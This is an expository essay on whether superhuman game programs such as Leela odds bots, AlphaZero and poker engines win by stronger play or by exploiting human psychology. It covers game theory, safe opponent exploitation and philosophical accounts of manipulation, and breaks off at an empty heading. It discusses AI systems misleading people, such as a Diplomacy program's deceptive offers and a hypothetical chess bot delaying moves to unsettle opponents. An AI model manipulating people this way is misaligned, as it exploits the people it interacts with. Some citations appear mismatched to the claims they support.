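# Whether superhuman game-playing systems exploit human psychology or simply play better

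## The question and what a reader needs to know first

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and several other games. A program might win because its moves would be strong against any opponent, or because it steers people into the mistakes that people are prone to make. The result of a game rarely shows which of these happened, and LeelaQueenOdds illustrates why. It is a version of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine (a program that plays chess). It starts every game without its queen, the strongest piece, and its developers adapted it to human opponents rather than perfect ones.

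*How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, by a Dutch chess club member who plays online as ArnieChipmunk, describes what happened when some of the club's players took on the program. Most of them had ratings of 2200 or more from FIDE, the international chess federation, which is well above ordinary club level. They laughed at the handicap, took turns at fast games, and lost the first three. They fell for tricks, misjudged endgames and noticed attacks on their king too late. Others report much the same. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player's account of games against a sister program with a wider choice of handicaps, likens the experience to playing while tired: "I just keep blundering."

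The engine may have outplayed these people, or it may have exploited their weaknesses. A player who finds a slightly better move every turn will eventually win back a queen, and chess players have always lost that way to stronger opponents. But ArnieChipmunk noticed that the program avoided exchanging pieces, chose openings that looked ridiculous, and in one endgame kept repeating a defence that another engine, Stockfish, did not rate as the best. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, whose playing strength was only about 1100, estimated a win rate of about 90% against ordinary Stockfish when given an extra queen. Yet an engine fitted to people beat experts at the same handicap. The comparison is loose because titotal's was one person's informal experiment and nobody matched the thinking time, but it suggests that general playing strength may not fully explain the engine's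 wins.

### How a program chooses a move

Most chess programs have two parts. An evaluation function scores how good a position is. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and applies the evaluation function to the positions it reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored positions with a weighted sum of features that human experts had chosen, such as the remaining pieces, king safety and pawn structure.

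The classical way to combine the two parts is minimax. The program works backwards from the end of its search to the present position, assuming that it will pick the move with the highest number on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest on theirs. Suppose it can either make a quiet move worth 0 or set a trap. If the opponent finds the one correct reply to the trap, the program ends up a pawn down (−1); otherwise, it wins a rook (+5). Minimax scores the trap at −1 and plays the quiet move, however hard the correct reply is to find. An opponent model, which predicts what this opponent will do, can lead the program to choose differently in the same position. If the model predicts that people miss the reply seven times in ten, the trap scores 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2, and the program sets it.

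AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the handmade evaluation with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system learned by self-play, or playing against itself. It knew only the rules and began with random moves. At each turn, a search ran many short simulations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rated highly and that earlier simulations had rarely tried. After each game, training brought the network's estimated result closer to the actual one and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured. The updated network then played the next games.

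In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of self-play training. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises a fuller evaluation in which the system won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its training used no human games. AlphaZero may still reach positions that people handle badly, but nothing in its training selected for them.

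Search adds a great deal of strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one self-play network was rated 1,658 when it played its top-ranked move without searching, and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move. The returns diminish, since the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Strong play doesn't strictly require search, however. A DeepMind network that picks its move from the current position alone, without looking ahead, reached grandmaster level in fast online games, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

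Many systems learn from human games, but for different purposes. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, both used them as a source of good moves. Deep Blue drew its openings from a book covering more than 700,000 grandmaster games. AlphaGo learned first from 30 million examples of expert moves and then by playing against itself (Epstein, 2022, *Playing for More than the Win*).

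Maia is a neural network chess engine trained on human games to predict the move a person would play, good or bad. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues built it by training AlphaZero's design on online human games and removing the search (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). They made nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, and each was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated near its own band. At its best, Maia picks the move the human played 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for the chess engine Leela and 38% for Stockfish (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*).

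When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could search, the shallower versions generally predicted human moves worse than the strongest one did. This was true even for fairly weak players, who see less far ahead themselves. Human mistakes have their own pattern, which a program has to learn from people.

### What "superhuman" and an Elo rating mean

A system is superhuman at a game if it reliably beats the best human players under stated conditions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that chess systems reached this level by 2005 at the latest, playing from the normal starting position. Whether a system qualifies can depend on conditions such as the time limit. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of the chess program Leela that played without one of its knights, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine*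 (2025). Those were blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even against Leela with the same missing knight under classical time limits, where a game can take hours. Nakamura's classical rating was higher, at 2792 in spring 2026, according to Lichess, a free chess site.

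These ratings are Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who leads by 200 points has an expected score of about 0.76, and one who leads by 400 has about 0.91. After a game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a factor of 10, a player who leads by 200 points gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

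On one of the main engine lists, Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 and Leela 3444. From Stockfish's rating and Nakamura's, the formula predicts that Nakamura would score about 0.7 points in 100 games, but the two ratings are not strictly comparable. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains that a rating has meaning only within the group of players whose games produced it, and engine lists and the FIDE list cover separate groups, though they use the same units. Ratings for the same games can differ by hundreds of points between scales. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which a bot gave up its queen for a knight, and its games put it at about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's.

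Elo ratings are also of limited use for this question because they reflect how often a player wins, not how. If two engines with equal ratings against people each gain 150 points, one by calculating better and the other by setting traps that people fall into, their ratings against people will still be equal. Their ratings against other engines might differ.

### Four things that "exploiting psychology" can mean

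People who say that a machine exploits human psychology do not all mean the same thing, and the claims need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the machine benefits from human limits of calculation and attention, since a person can hold only so many variations in mind and has only so much time. In the November 2025 Jerusalem tournament, players from strong amateurs up to two International Masters (the title below grandmaster) started a full rook ahead. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 of the 31 games at those odds, drew eight and lost five. It won through the kind of complicated tactics that masters can usually work out given enough time, but the complications kept coming until somebody overlooked something. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some people lost with 90 to 92%.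 Thinking time clearly matters in such games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the strength of the queen-odds bot anywhere from 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. But people play worse against anyone when they have less time, so the effect of the clock does not by itself show that an engine is doing anything special.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. A biased player errs in the same direction each time, unlike a tired player, who may err in any direction, so an opponent who has learned the bias can prepare for it. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) describes a system that Amir Dezfouli and colleagues built to do this in three simple games. They first trained a network to imitate people's choices in each game. They then trained a second network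 to influence the first, because training it on live people would have taken much longer, and finally tested the second network against real people.

Chess is a less clear example. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, or make a serious mistake, and whether many of the people who reached a common position would blunder there. It did well at both, so blunders are to some degree predictable. But many people may blunder in a position because they share a mistaken habit or because the position is hard, and we can't tell which from a count of blunders.

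Emotions can also weaken a person's play. Fear can make a player too passive, overconfidence can make one careless, and frustration can ruin a won position. ArnieChipmunk's story includes at least two of these. The team began by laughing at the task. Later, against the knight-odds version, the author drew or lost many nearly won games "out of sheer frustration", and at one point was resigning most games within the first few moves. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) saw frustration in Nakamura too, when the bot kept avoiding exchanges. These accounts cannot establish that the engine targeted the players' emotions. Leela's network takes in the position on the board and has no information about anyone's mood. A person can become furious with a machine that is only playing chess.

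The remaining possibility is that a system changes what its opponent believes, through talk or through signals. Chess leaves little room for this because both players see the whole board. There is much more room in poker, where a large bet on a weak hand works if the opponent takes it as a sign of a strong one. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between moves, make promises and sometimes break them. Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta, paired a planning engine with a language model that wrote messages to the human players. What these messages lead players to believe about Cicero's intentions affects how they move.

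One game can involve several of these. The Dutch players ran short of time, met positions they had never studied, and in at least one case lost their temper, though nobody tried to persuade them of anything.

### Why the answer matters

AI systems already influence people outside games. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that conversational AI is more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to persuade. Games are a natural place to look for a hint of how far such influence might go, because they have the longest record of machines overtaking people. *Levels of superpersuasion* uses chess to argue that intelligence cannot always make up for restricted means. It argues that a far superhuman chess program with half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player, and that a far superhuman persuader with only 500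 words might fail in a similar way.

This reasoning assumes that winning games and manipulating people draw on the same ability. If game-playing systems win by manipulating their opponents, their results are evidence about what AI could do to people elsewhere, and the results at queen odds should worry anyone who relies on a large head start. But if they win by seeing further ahead on the board, the results are evidence about calculation and only weak evidence about persuasion.

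How a system exploits people matters, as well as whether it does. We may learn something from an engine that wins because people run out of time about systems that produce more material than anyone can check, but not much about changing a person's mind. Whether that engine manipulates anyone depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers offer several. A program that learns the tendencies in people's choices is more relevant to the worry about influence, and a program that negotiates is more relevant still, because it has to get people to believe things.

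## What game theory says about playing well and playing the opponent

Game theory distinguishes strategies that are good against everybody from strategies that are good against a particular opponent. The distinction is clearest in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where whatever one player wins the other loses.

### Value, best response and exploitability

A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation a player could meet. It can include chance, as in "bluff with this hand one time in five". Write u(s, t) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses strategy t. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the most one player can guarantee is exactly the amount to which the other can hold them. That amount is the value of the game, v:

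v = max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)]

An equilibrium strategy guarantees v whatever the opponent does. A best response to t is the strategy that earns the most against t, and it may do badly against anything else. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, give the usual measure of how badly:

exploitability of s = v − min over t of u(s, t)

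An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it can leave money on the table. If the opponent is stuck on a poor strategy t, a best response earns more than v, and an equilibrium player may earn only v. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the most that the equilibrium player can forgo:

best-response gain against t = max over s of u(s, t) − v

Exploitability measures how much a player's strategy could lose to an opponent who plays the best response to it. The best-response gain is the most the player can gain by playing the best response to the opponent's strategy. Exploitative play accepts some exploitability to get some of that gain.

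### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time. Against an opponent who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, this strategy earns an average of 0 a round, as it does against everyone. The best response is to always play paper, which earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

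Mixing the two strategies softens both numbers. A player who plays paper outright a fraction m of the time, and the uniform strategy otherwise, earns 0.25m against the rock-lover and loses m a round to constant scissors. Each point of gain costs four points of risk, whatever the value of m. Other blends do better:

| Rock / paper / scissors | Average against the rock-lover | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
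| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (uniform) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 (half uniform, half always-paper) | +0.125 | −0.5 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 (always paper) | +0.25 | −1 |

The third strategy plays as much paper as the second but replaces the remaining scissors with rock. It earns more because scissors mostly loses to the opponent's rocks, and it risks less because rock beats the scissors an opponent could play against all that paper.

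In 2007 Johanson and colleagues proposed a general method for finding such blends, called the restricted Nash response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* explains that the player imagines an altered game, in which the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability p and can otherwise play freely, and computes an equilibrium for that game. Against the rock-lover, the method gives the uniform strategy when p is below 2/3, one-third rock and two-thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always-paper when p is above 8/9. The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the gain of always-paper with a third of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes more generally that, for some values of p, a player becomes much less exploitable while giving up only a little profit.

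In rock-paper-scissors, you can exploit an opponent only by becoming exploitable yourself, but this isn't true of every game. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the odds games and presents this trade-off as a paradox.

### How an equilibrium strategy beats people

Rock-paper-scissors is also misleading because the uniform strategy only breaks even in the long run. All three replies do equally well against it, so an opponent can't make a mistake, whereas most games offer many chances to make one.

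Suppose we add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, leaf, which beats scissors but loses to rock and paper. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is still an equilibrium strategy, and leaf loses an average of 1/3 of a point against it. Leaf can look playable because it still wins a third of the time. Someone who throws it one round in ten loses an average of 1/30 of a point per round, and the equilibrium player gains that amount without noticing the mistake.

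Many poker mistakes lose money even against an opponent who knows nothing about the player making them. Calling with a slightly weak hand, for example, works some of the time but loses money over thousands of hands. A player can therefore profit from such mistakes without studying the opponent. Libratus, a poker program that defeated top professionals one-on-one, relied on this approach, according to Jeary and Turrini. Even its bluffs need no insight into people. Suppose the pot holds 100 and a player bets another 100, either with the best hand or with nothing. A caller risks 100 to win 200. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0 on average, so the caller cannot gain by calling more or less often. The person facing the bluff may still feel outwitted, even though it works through arithmetic.

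Similarly, a chess player who never makes a losing move from a drawn position cannot lose, and wins whenever the opponent makes one. Human weakness decides these games even though the winning strategy doesn't take it into account. So people's mistakes, even predictable ones, are not evidence that the machine was targeting them.

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, compared with roughly 10^43 for chess, so programs group similar hands and bet sizes, solve the smaller game, and translate the solution back to the full game. This introduces some exploitability, but how much that matters in practice is less clear. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with one-on-one results, since it measures the worst case and ignores how likely any opponent is to find it. A program could therefore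 beat every human and still be highly exploitable.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

According to *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), equilibrium play is too conservative against imperfect opponents, but a best response to an estimated model of the opponent can backfire if the estimate is wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Jeary and Turrini report that Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

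Their solution depends on gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing something that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy, as with leaf. The player keeps a running budget, k, which starts at 0. Each round, the player works out the best response to a model of the opponent, along with that response's exploitability. If the budget covers it, the player uses the best response, and otherwise falls back on the equilibrium strategy. Afterwards the budget changes:

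new k = old k + u(strategy just played, opponent's observed move) − v

In the game with leaf, each leaf the opponent plays against the equilibrium strategy adds 1/3 to the budget. After three leaves the budget is 1, enough to cover the possible loss from one round of always-paper. If the opponent answers with scissors, the budget drops to 0 and the player returns to the equilibrium. If the opponent plays another leaf, the budget rises to 2 and the player continues the exploitation. The formula uses the average result of the player's strategy, not the points actually won, so luck does not add to the budget.

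The budget never falls below zero, so the player's expected total never falls below what the equilibrium would have guaranteed. An opponent who plays badly on purpose to set a trap can expect to win back no more than they gave away. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move is a best response to the uniform strategy, so there are no gifts, the budget stays at zero, and the Lichess paradox holds.

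The original guarantee needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for full-sized poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst case of the program's existing approximate strategy, and guarantee that the program will do no worse than that. The main algorithm they adapt also needs to see the opponent's cards after each hand, but in poker a player who folds usually doesn't show them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because strategies for large games tend to be exploitable anyway. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets in advance how far the program's worst case may fall below the starting strategy's guarantee. This limit applies to every strategy the program uses, including those used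 only to learn about the opponent. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may lose the extra profit, but its worst case stays within the limit.

A program can therefore play soundly and still exploit its opponents, so evidence that it is very hard to beat doesn't show that it ignores them.

### What perfect play leaves open in chess

With best play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and usually several moves preserve that result. If the starting position is a draw, as most players believe, nearly every first move probably keeps the draw. A perfect player that considers only the theoretical result might therefore push an edge pawn as readily as a central one. It would never lose, but competent opponents could draw against it easily. Another perfect player could use a strong engine to choose drawing moves that keep pressure on the opponent. Both players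 have an exploitability of zero, but they would probably score very differently against people.

A player who maximises the expected result against one known opponent could play a theoretically losing move if that opponent would not find the refutation. Such a player could beat the known opponent more often than a minimax player does and still lose to the minimax player. Elo ratings rank all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent both facts.

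Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, found the same gap in how chess writers annotate games. A question mark after a move can record a real change, such as a win thrown away. But no move can turn a theoretical draw into a win, because even the best move only preserves the position's theoretical value. Jansen concluded that when annotators praise a move with an exclamation mark, they must be referring to its "psychological" aspects.

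Two years later Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, asked when a deliberately inferior move pays, and called the practice speculative play. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. The opponent errs half the time, and each error costs them D. The inferior move costs the program d. The program predicts that the opponent will err after the inferior move and reply correctly after the best one, but its predictions are wrong a fraction e of the time. On average the inferior move gains (1 − e)D − d and the best move gains eD. The inferior move is better only if

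D / d > 1 / (1 − 2e)

If one prediction in ten is wrong, the opponent's error must be at least 1.25 times as large as the program's sacrifice. If four in ten are wrong, it must be at least five times as large. Very strong opponents rarely err and very weak ones err anyway, so speculative play works best against players in between. When two moves are equally good, the program sacrifices nothing by choosing either, so any prediction better than a coin toss helps without adding risk.

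Jansen tested this on the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side should win, but a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A database gave the exact distance to the win in every position. People played the queen's side against programs that defended with the rook. Some programs always chose a move that delayed the loss as long as possible. Others could choose to lose a few moves sooner to reach positions that looked hard for a human, assuming that people favour moves such as checks.

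The difficult positions did produce more errors. In the first series, four people and a chess computer lost an average of 0.99 moves per turn against a perfect defender and 1.36 against the speculative one. But after subtracting the moves the speculative program sacrificed, the net figure was 0.94, slightly worse for the defender than perfect play. A second series was similar, and neither showed a significant net gain. The sacrifices were probably too large. Jansen's analysis implied that giving up much more than one move at a time could not produce a net gain in this endgame, and the programs could give up three or four.

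Single positions show the effect more clearly. In one, the program was defending, and its king had two reasonable squares. The better move left the opponent, who had the queen, 19 moves from winning, with five best replies out of 30. The other left the opponent 18 moves from winning, but with only one best reply, a king move that gave no check and made no threat. The program chose the second move. Its opponent, an International Master, missed the best reply, and the mistake made the win four moves longer.

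The chess computer among the subjects, ChipTest, also erred more against the speculative programs. Its average loss rose from 0.67 to 0.90 moves per turn in one series and from 0.72 to 1.19 in the other. It played only seven games, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the positions were hard partly for reasons that are not specific to humans. When only one reply in 30 is good, any player that cannot calculate to the end will have trouble finding it.

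Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* models this general kind of fallibility with imaginary players, each of whom has a competence level, c. When a player is winning, the probability of moving to a given position is proportional to a^(−c), where a is the number of moves from that position to the win. At c = 0 the player moves at random, and as c grows the play approaches perfection. Given a choice between positions 10 and 12 moves from the win, a player with c = 20 picks the shorter route about 97% of the time. A perfect defender can use the model to choose between equally good moves, and the choice may depend on the opponent's competence. In one position, one rook move sets more problems for weak players, but another is better against anyone with c above 6.3.

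Haworth applied the model to two famous games in which grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle, a program with a complete database for this endgame. Browne failed to win the first within 50 moves and won the second on exactly the 50th. Haworth started by treating every possible level of competence as equally likely, then updated these probabilities after each of Browne's moves. Belle apparently picked at random among equally good moves. In the second game it had a real choice four times and, by Haworth's estimate, chose well only once. Against a player of about Browne's level, the best choices would have been worth roughly 0.3 of a move. Because Browne won on the last permitted move, even that might have been enough for a second draw. Deliberately inferior moves would probably never have been worthwhile.

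This work is harder to extend to full chess because no database covers the whole game. Jansen suggested modelling the human as the same program with a shallower search, and steering towards positions where shallow and deep searches give different results. In a 1991 match, Vasyl Ivanchuk missed a probable win by choosing the queen move that the program Deep Thought also ranked first when it searched six or seven half-moves ahead. Deep Thought ranked the better move first only when it searched at least eight. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that shallow versions of Stockfish predict human moves worse than the strongest version does, which is evidence against using a shallow search as a general model of people. Search-contempt, a more recent technique for chess engines, also builds a weaker opponent into the search.

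AlphaZero falls somewhere between these approaches. After self-play training, it scores a theoretically drawn position highly if fallible copies of itself often won from there. In effect, it models a fallible machine opponent similar to itself and favours positions that are hard for such an opponent.

### Beating a biased player without knowing the score

In all these cases, the stronger side also knew the game very well. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) removes that advantage. It considers a repeated game like rock-paper-scissors with n options, each of which beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The opponent knows the rules, but the exploiter sees only what the opponent plays, without knowing which option beats which or ever learning who won a round.

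Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz showed earlier that a player in this position can roughly break even by making sure that each pairing of options comes up about as often as its reverse. Blum and Dutz show that the player can win nearly every round if the opponent follows a known bias without randomness.

The proof uses the opponent's replies to learn the rules of the game. If an opponent always plays whatever would have beaten your last move, you can play each option once and record the reply that follows. Those replies give you a complete list of what beats what. From then on, you can predict the opponent's next move from your own last move and use the list to beat it. With n options this takes n + 1 rounds, or four in rock-paper-scissors, and you win every later round.

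Another of their opponents commits the gambler's fallacy and always prepares for the option the exploiter has played least, as if it were overdue. The exploiter first uses two passes through the options to learn what it needs, then stops playing one of them. If it stops playing rock, the opponent continues to treat rock as overdue and plays paper to guard against it, so the exploiter wins every time with scissors. The learning takes at most eight rounds in rock-paper-scissors.

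Blum and Dutz prove similar results for opponents who repeat a winning move and change a losing one, and for those who play whatever would have done best against all the exploiter's past moves. In a game with n options, against an opponent of the first kind who also changes after a tie, the exploiter fails to win at most 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds, or 13 in rock-paper-scissors. For opponents who consider all past moves, the bound grows exponentially with n.

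A player can predict the opponent's moves and still lose. Blum and Dutz construct a six-option game in which the exploiter predicts every move correctly but is wrong about the rules. It expects to win every round, but it ties one in three and loses the rest, and nothing it observes reveals the mistake.

This is about as pure a case of exploitation as theory offers, since the exploiter wins despite knowing less about the game than its opponent. The result rests on strong assumptions. Someone who plays the same option every time reveals nothing about which option beats it, so no method can guarantee even one win against them. The exploiter also cannot distinguish some pairs of biases. A person who always plays the best reply to the exploiter's last move in rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like one who always plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed, and a method that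 beats one loses to the other.

The biggest limitation is that real people are not so consistent. Blum and Dutz cite an experiment in which rock-paper-scissors players only tended to repeat a move after winning and to shift after losing. They leave opponents who randomise for future work, and note that against some randomised strategies no exploiter can win more than the value of the game. It would take experiments to find out how much a machine can win from people whose biases are mixed with noise.

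### More than two players

The guarantee behind equilibrium play holds only for two players with opposed interests. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and each player averages 0. Now suppose two of them secretly agree to show the same face every round and pick that face at random. The third player, still following the equilibrium strategy, differs half the time and loses an average of 1 a round, and no other strategy would help.

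Games with more than two players, or with partly shared interests, can also have several equilibria whose strategies work badly when combined. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who follows one in a country that follows the other is likely to crash. Jeary and Turrini note that which strategy should count as optimal remains an open question even in very small zero-sum games with more than two players. *Safe Equilibrium* offers one way to include opponent models in such games. It extends the restricted Nash response by assuming that each opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response.

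In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player can ignore anything the opponent says, because the guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, two of them can talk and form an alliance that reduces what a third can earn. Influencing what other people believe can therefore be part of playing well in a game like Diplomacy.

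## What counts as manipulation in a game, and which tests would show it

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation in its broadest sense as getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. That would cover a bluff in poker and a false promise in Diplomacy, but also good advice and any chess sacrifice that an opponent accepts. Most philosophers therefore add a condition about how the influence works.

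### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little beyond imaginary cases, such as subliminal advertising that works. In a more influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This fits the exploitation of cognitive biases but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually recognize. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would include graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview.

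Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. A liar gives someone a false belief, but a manipulator can also give them an unsuitable emotion or draw their attention to the wrong thing. In 1996 Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states. Iago, who tricks Othello into baseless jealousy, is a common example.

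Nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone, so some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation when it makes refusal unpleasant but falls short of coercion. In 1978, Joel Rudinow tried to cover both trickery and pressure by saying that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. Under Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account", both lead people to make mistakes. A trick leads someone into a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement.

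### A bluff, a trap and a delay

Suppose a poker player bets the size of the pot with a worthless hand, and the opponent folds a better one. The opponent knows the bet may be a bluff and thinks about it, so the bet does not bypass the opponent's reasoning. Whether it is trickery depends partly on how often the player bluffs. If the player bluffs at the balanced rate from the earlier example, an opponent who puts the chance of a bluff at one in three is right. But a player who bluffs more often because this opponent folds too easily is exploiting a weakness. An onlooker who saw only one hand could not tell the two players apart.

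In chess, a player might leave a pawn undefended because the opponent would lose a rook by taking it. Both players can see the whole board, and the opponent could discover the danger by thinking, so it is hard to argue that the trap bypasses reason. But an opponent who concludes that the pawn is free has a false belief. The trap is trickery if the player left the pawn there to produce that belief, but not if the player simply thought this was the best move against anyone, even though the position and the result are the same.

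Many strong chess moves work even if the opponent makes no mistake, but a trap works only if the opponent is fooled. In an example from Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. A player who falls for a trap is like the police officer. A player who faces a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, is like the psychiatrist, because they understand what has happened and lose a piece anyway.

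Suppose an online chess program has chosen its reply but waits forty seconds to play it, because waiting makes people uneasy and they play worse. The delay gives the opponent no reason to prefer one move over another. It works by making the opponent nervous or by falsely suggesting that the program is in difficulty, and the opponent may never suspect that it is deliberate. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of bypassing reason, and it also fits the trickery account. It fits the pressure account less well because the discomfort isn't a penalty for any particular choice, and the opponent can't end it by giving in, short of resigning.

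### Four things to look for in a machine

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by machines in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The three cases compare as follows:

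| | Balanced poker bluff | Trap aimed at human errors | Delay meant to unsettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To bluff at the right rate against anyone | To reach positions where people go wrong | To make people uneasy |
| Intent | Plans for the range of possible hands | Plans around predicted human replies | Present if the program predicts the effect of waiting |
| Covertness | Hidden cards, but a familiar practice | Open board, partly hidden purpose | High until the opponent suspects |
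| Harm | Lost chips | A lost piece or game | A worse result and some discomfort |

Harm does little to distinguish manipulation from better play in a zero-sum game. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it, and almost every good move in such a game does that to the opponent.

Covertness is also awkward to apply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to win, so under this definition it could hardly manipulate anyone, however it chose its moves. A Diplomacy program could manipulate a player by offering an alliance while planning an attack. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

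Incentive and intent separate the balanced bluff from the other two cases more clearly. Neither is enough alone, because a system may never act on an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues point out that even an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance.

### Does agreeing to the rules make deception acceptable?

Few people object to a bluff in poker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, close to one that Marcia Baron has defended, on which we should presume that manipulation is wrong but can drop the presumption in some settings, such as games. On this view, trickery in a game is not wrong at all, rather than a small wrong outweighed by the fun of the game. Patricia Greenspan's view has a similar result. She suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and the terms at a poker table include bluffing.

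This defence covers only what the rules allow and what the players know. Chess players accept that opponents will set traps. They may also use their own clock time as they like, but the rules forbid distracting the opponent, so it is unclear whether a player may delay only to unsettle the other. Someone who believes that a bot always plays the objectively best move has agreed to less than someone who knows that its developers tuned it to human mistakes.

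A program that wins at poker or Diplomacy by misleading people has shown that it can mislead them under those conditions. The players' consent to the game may make the deception acceptable, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of what the program can do.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

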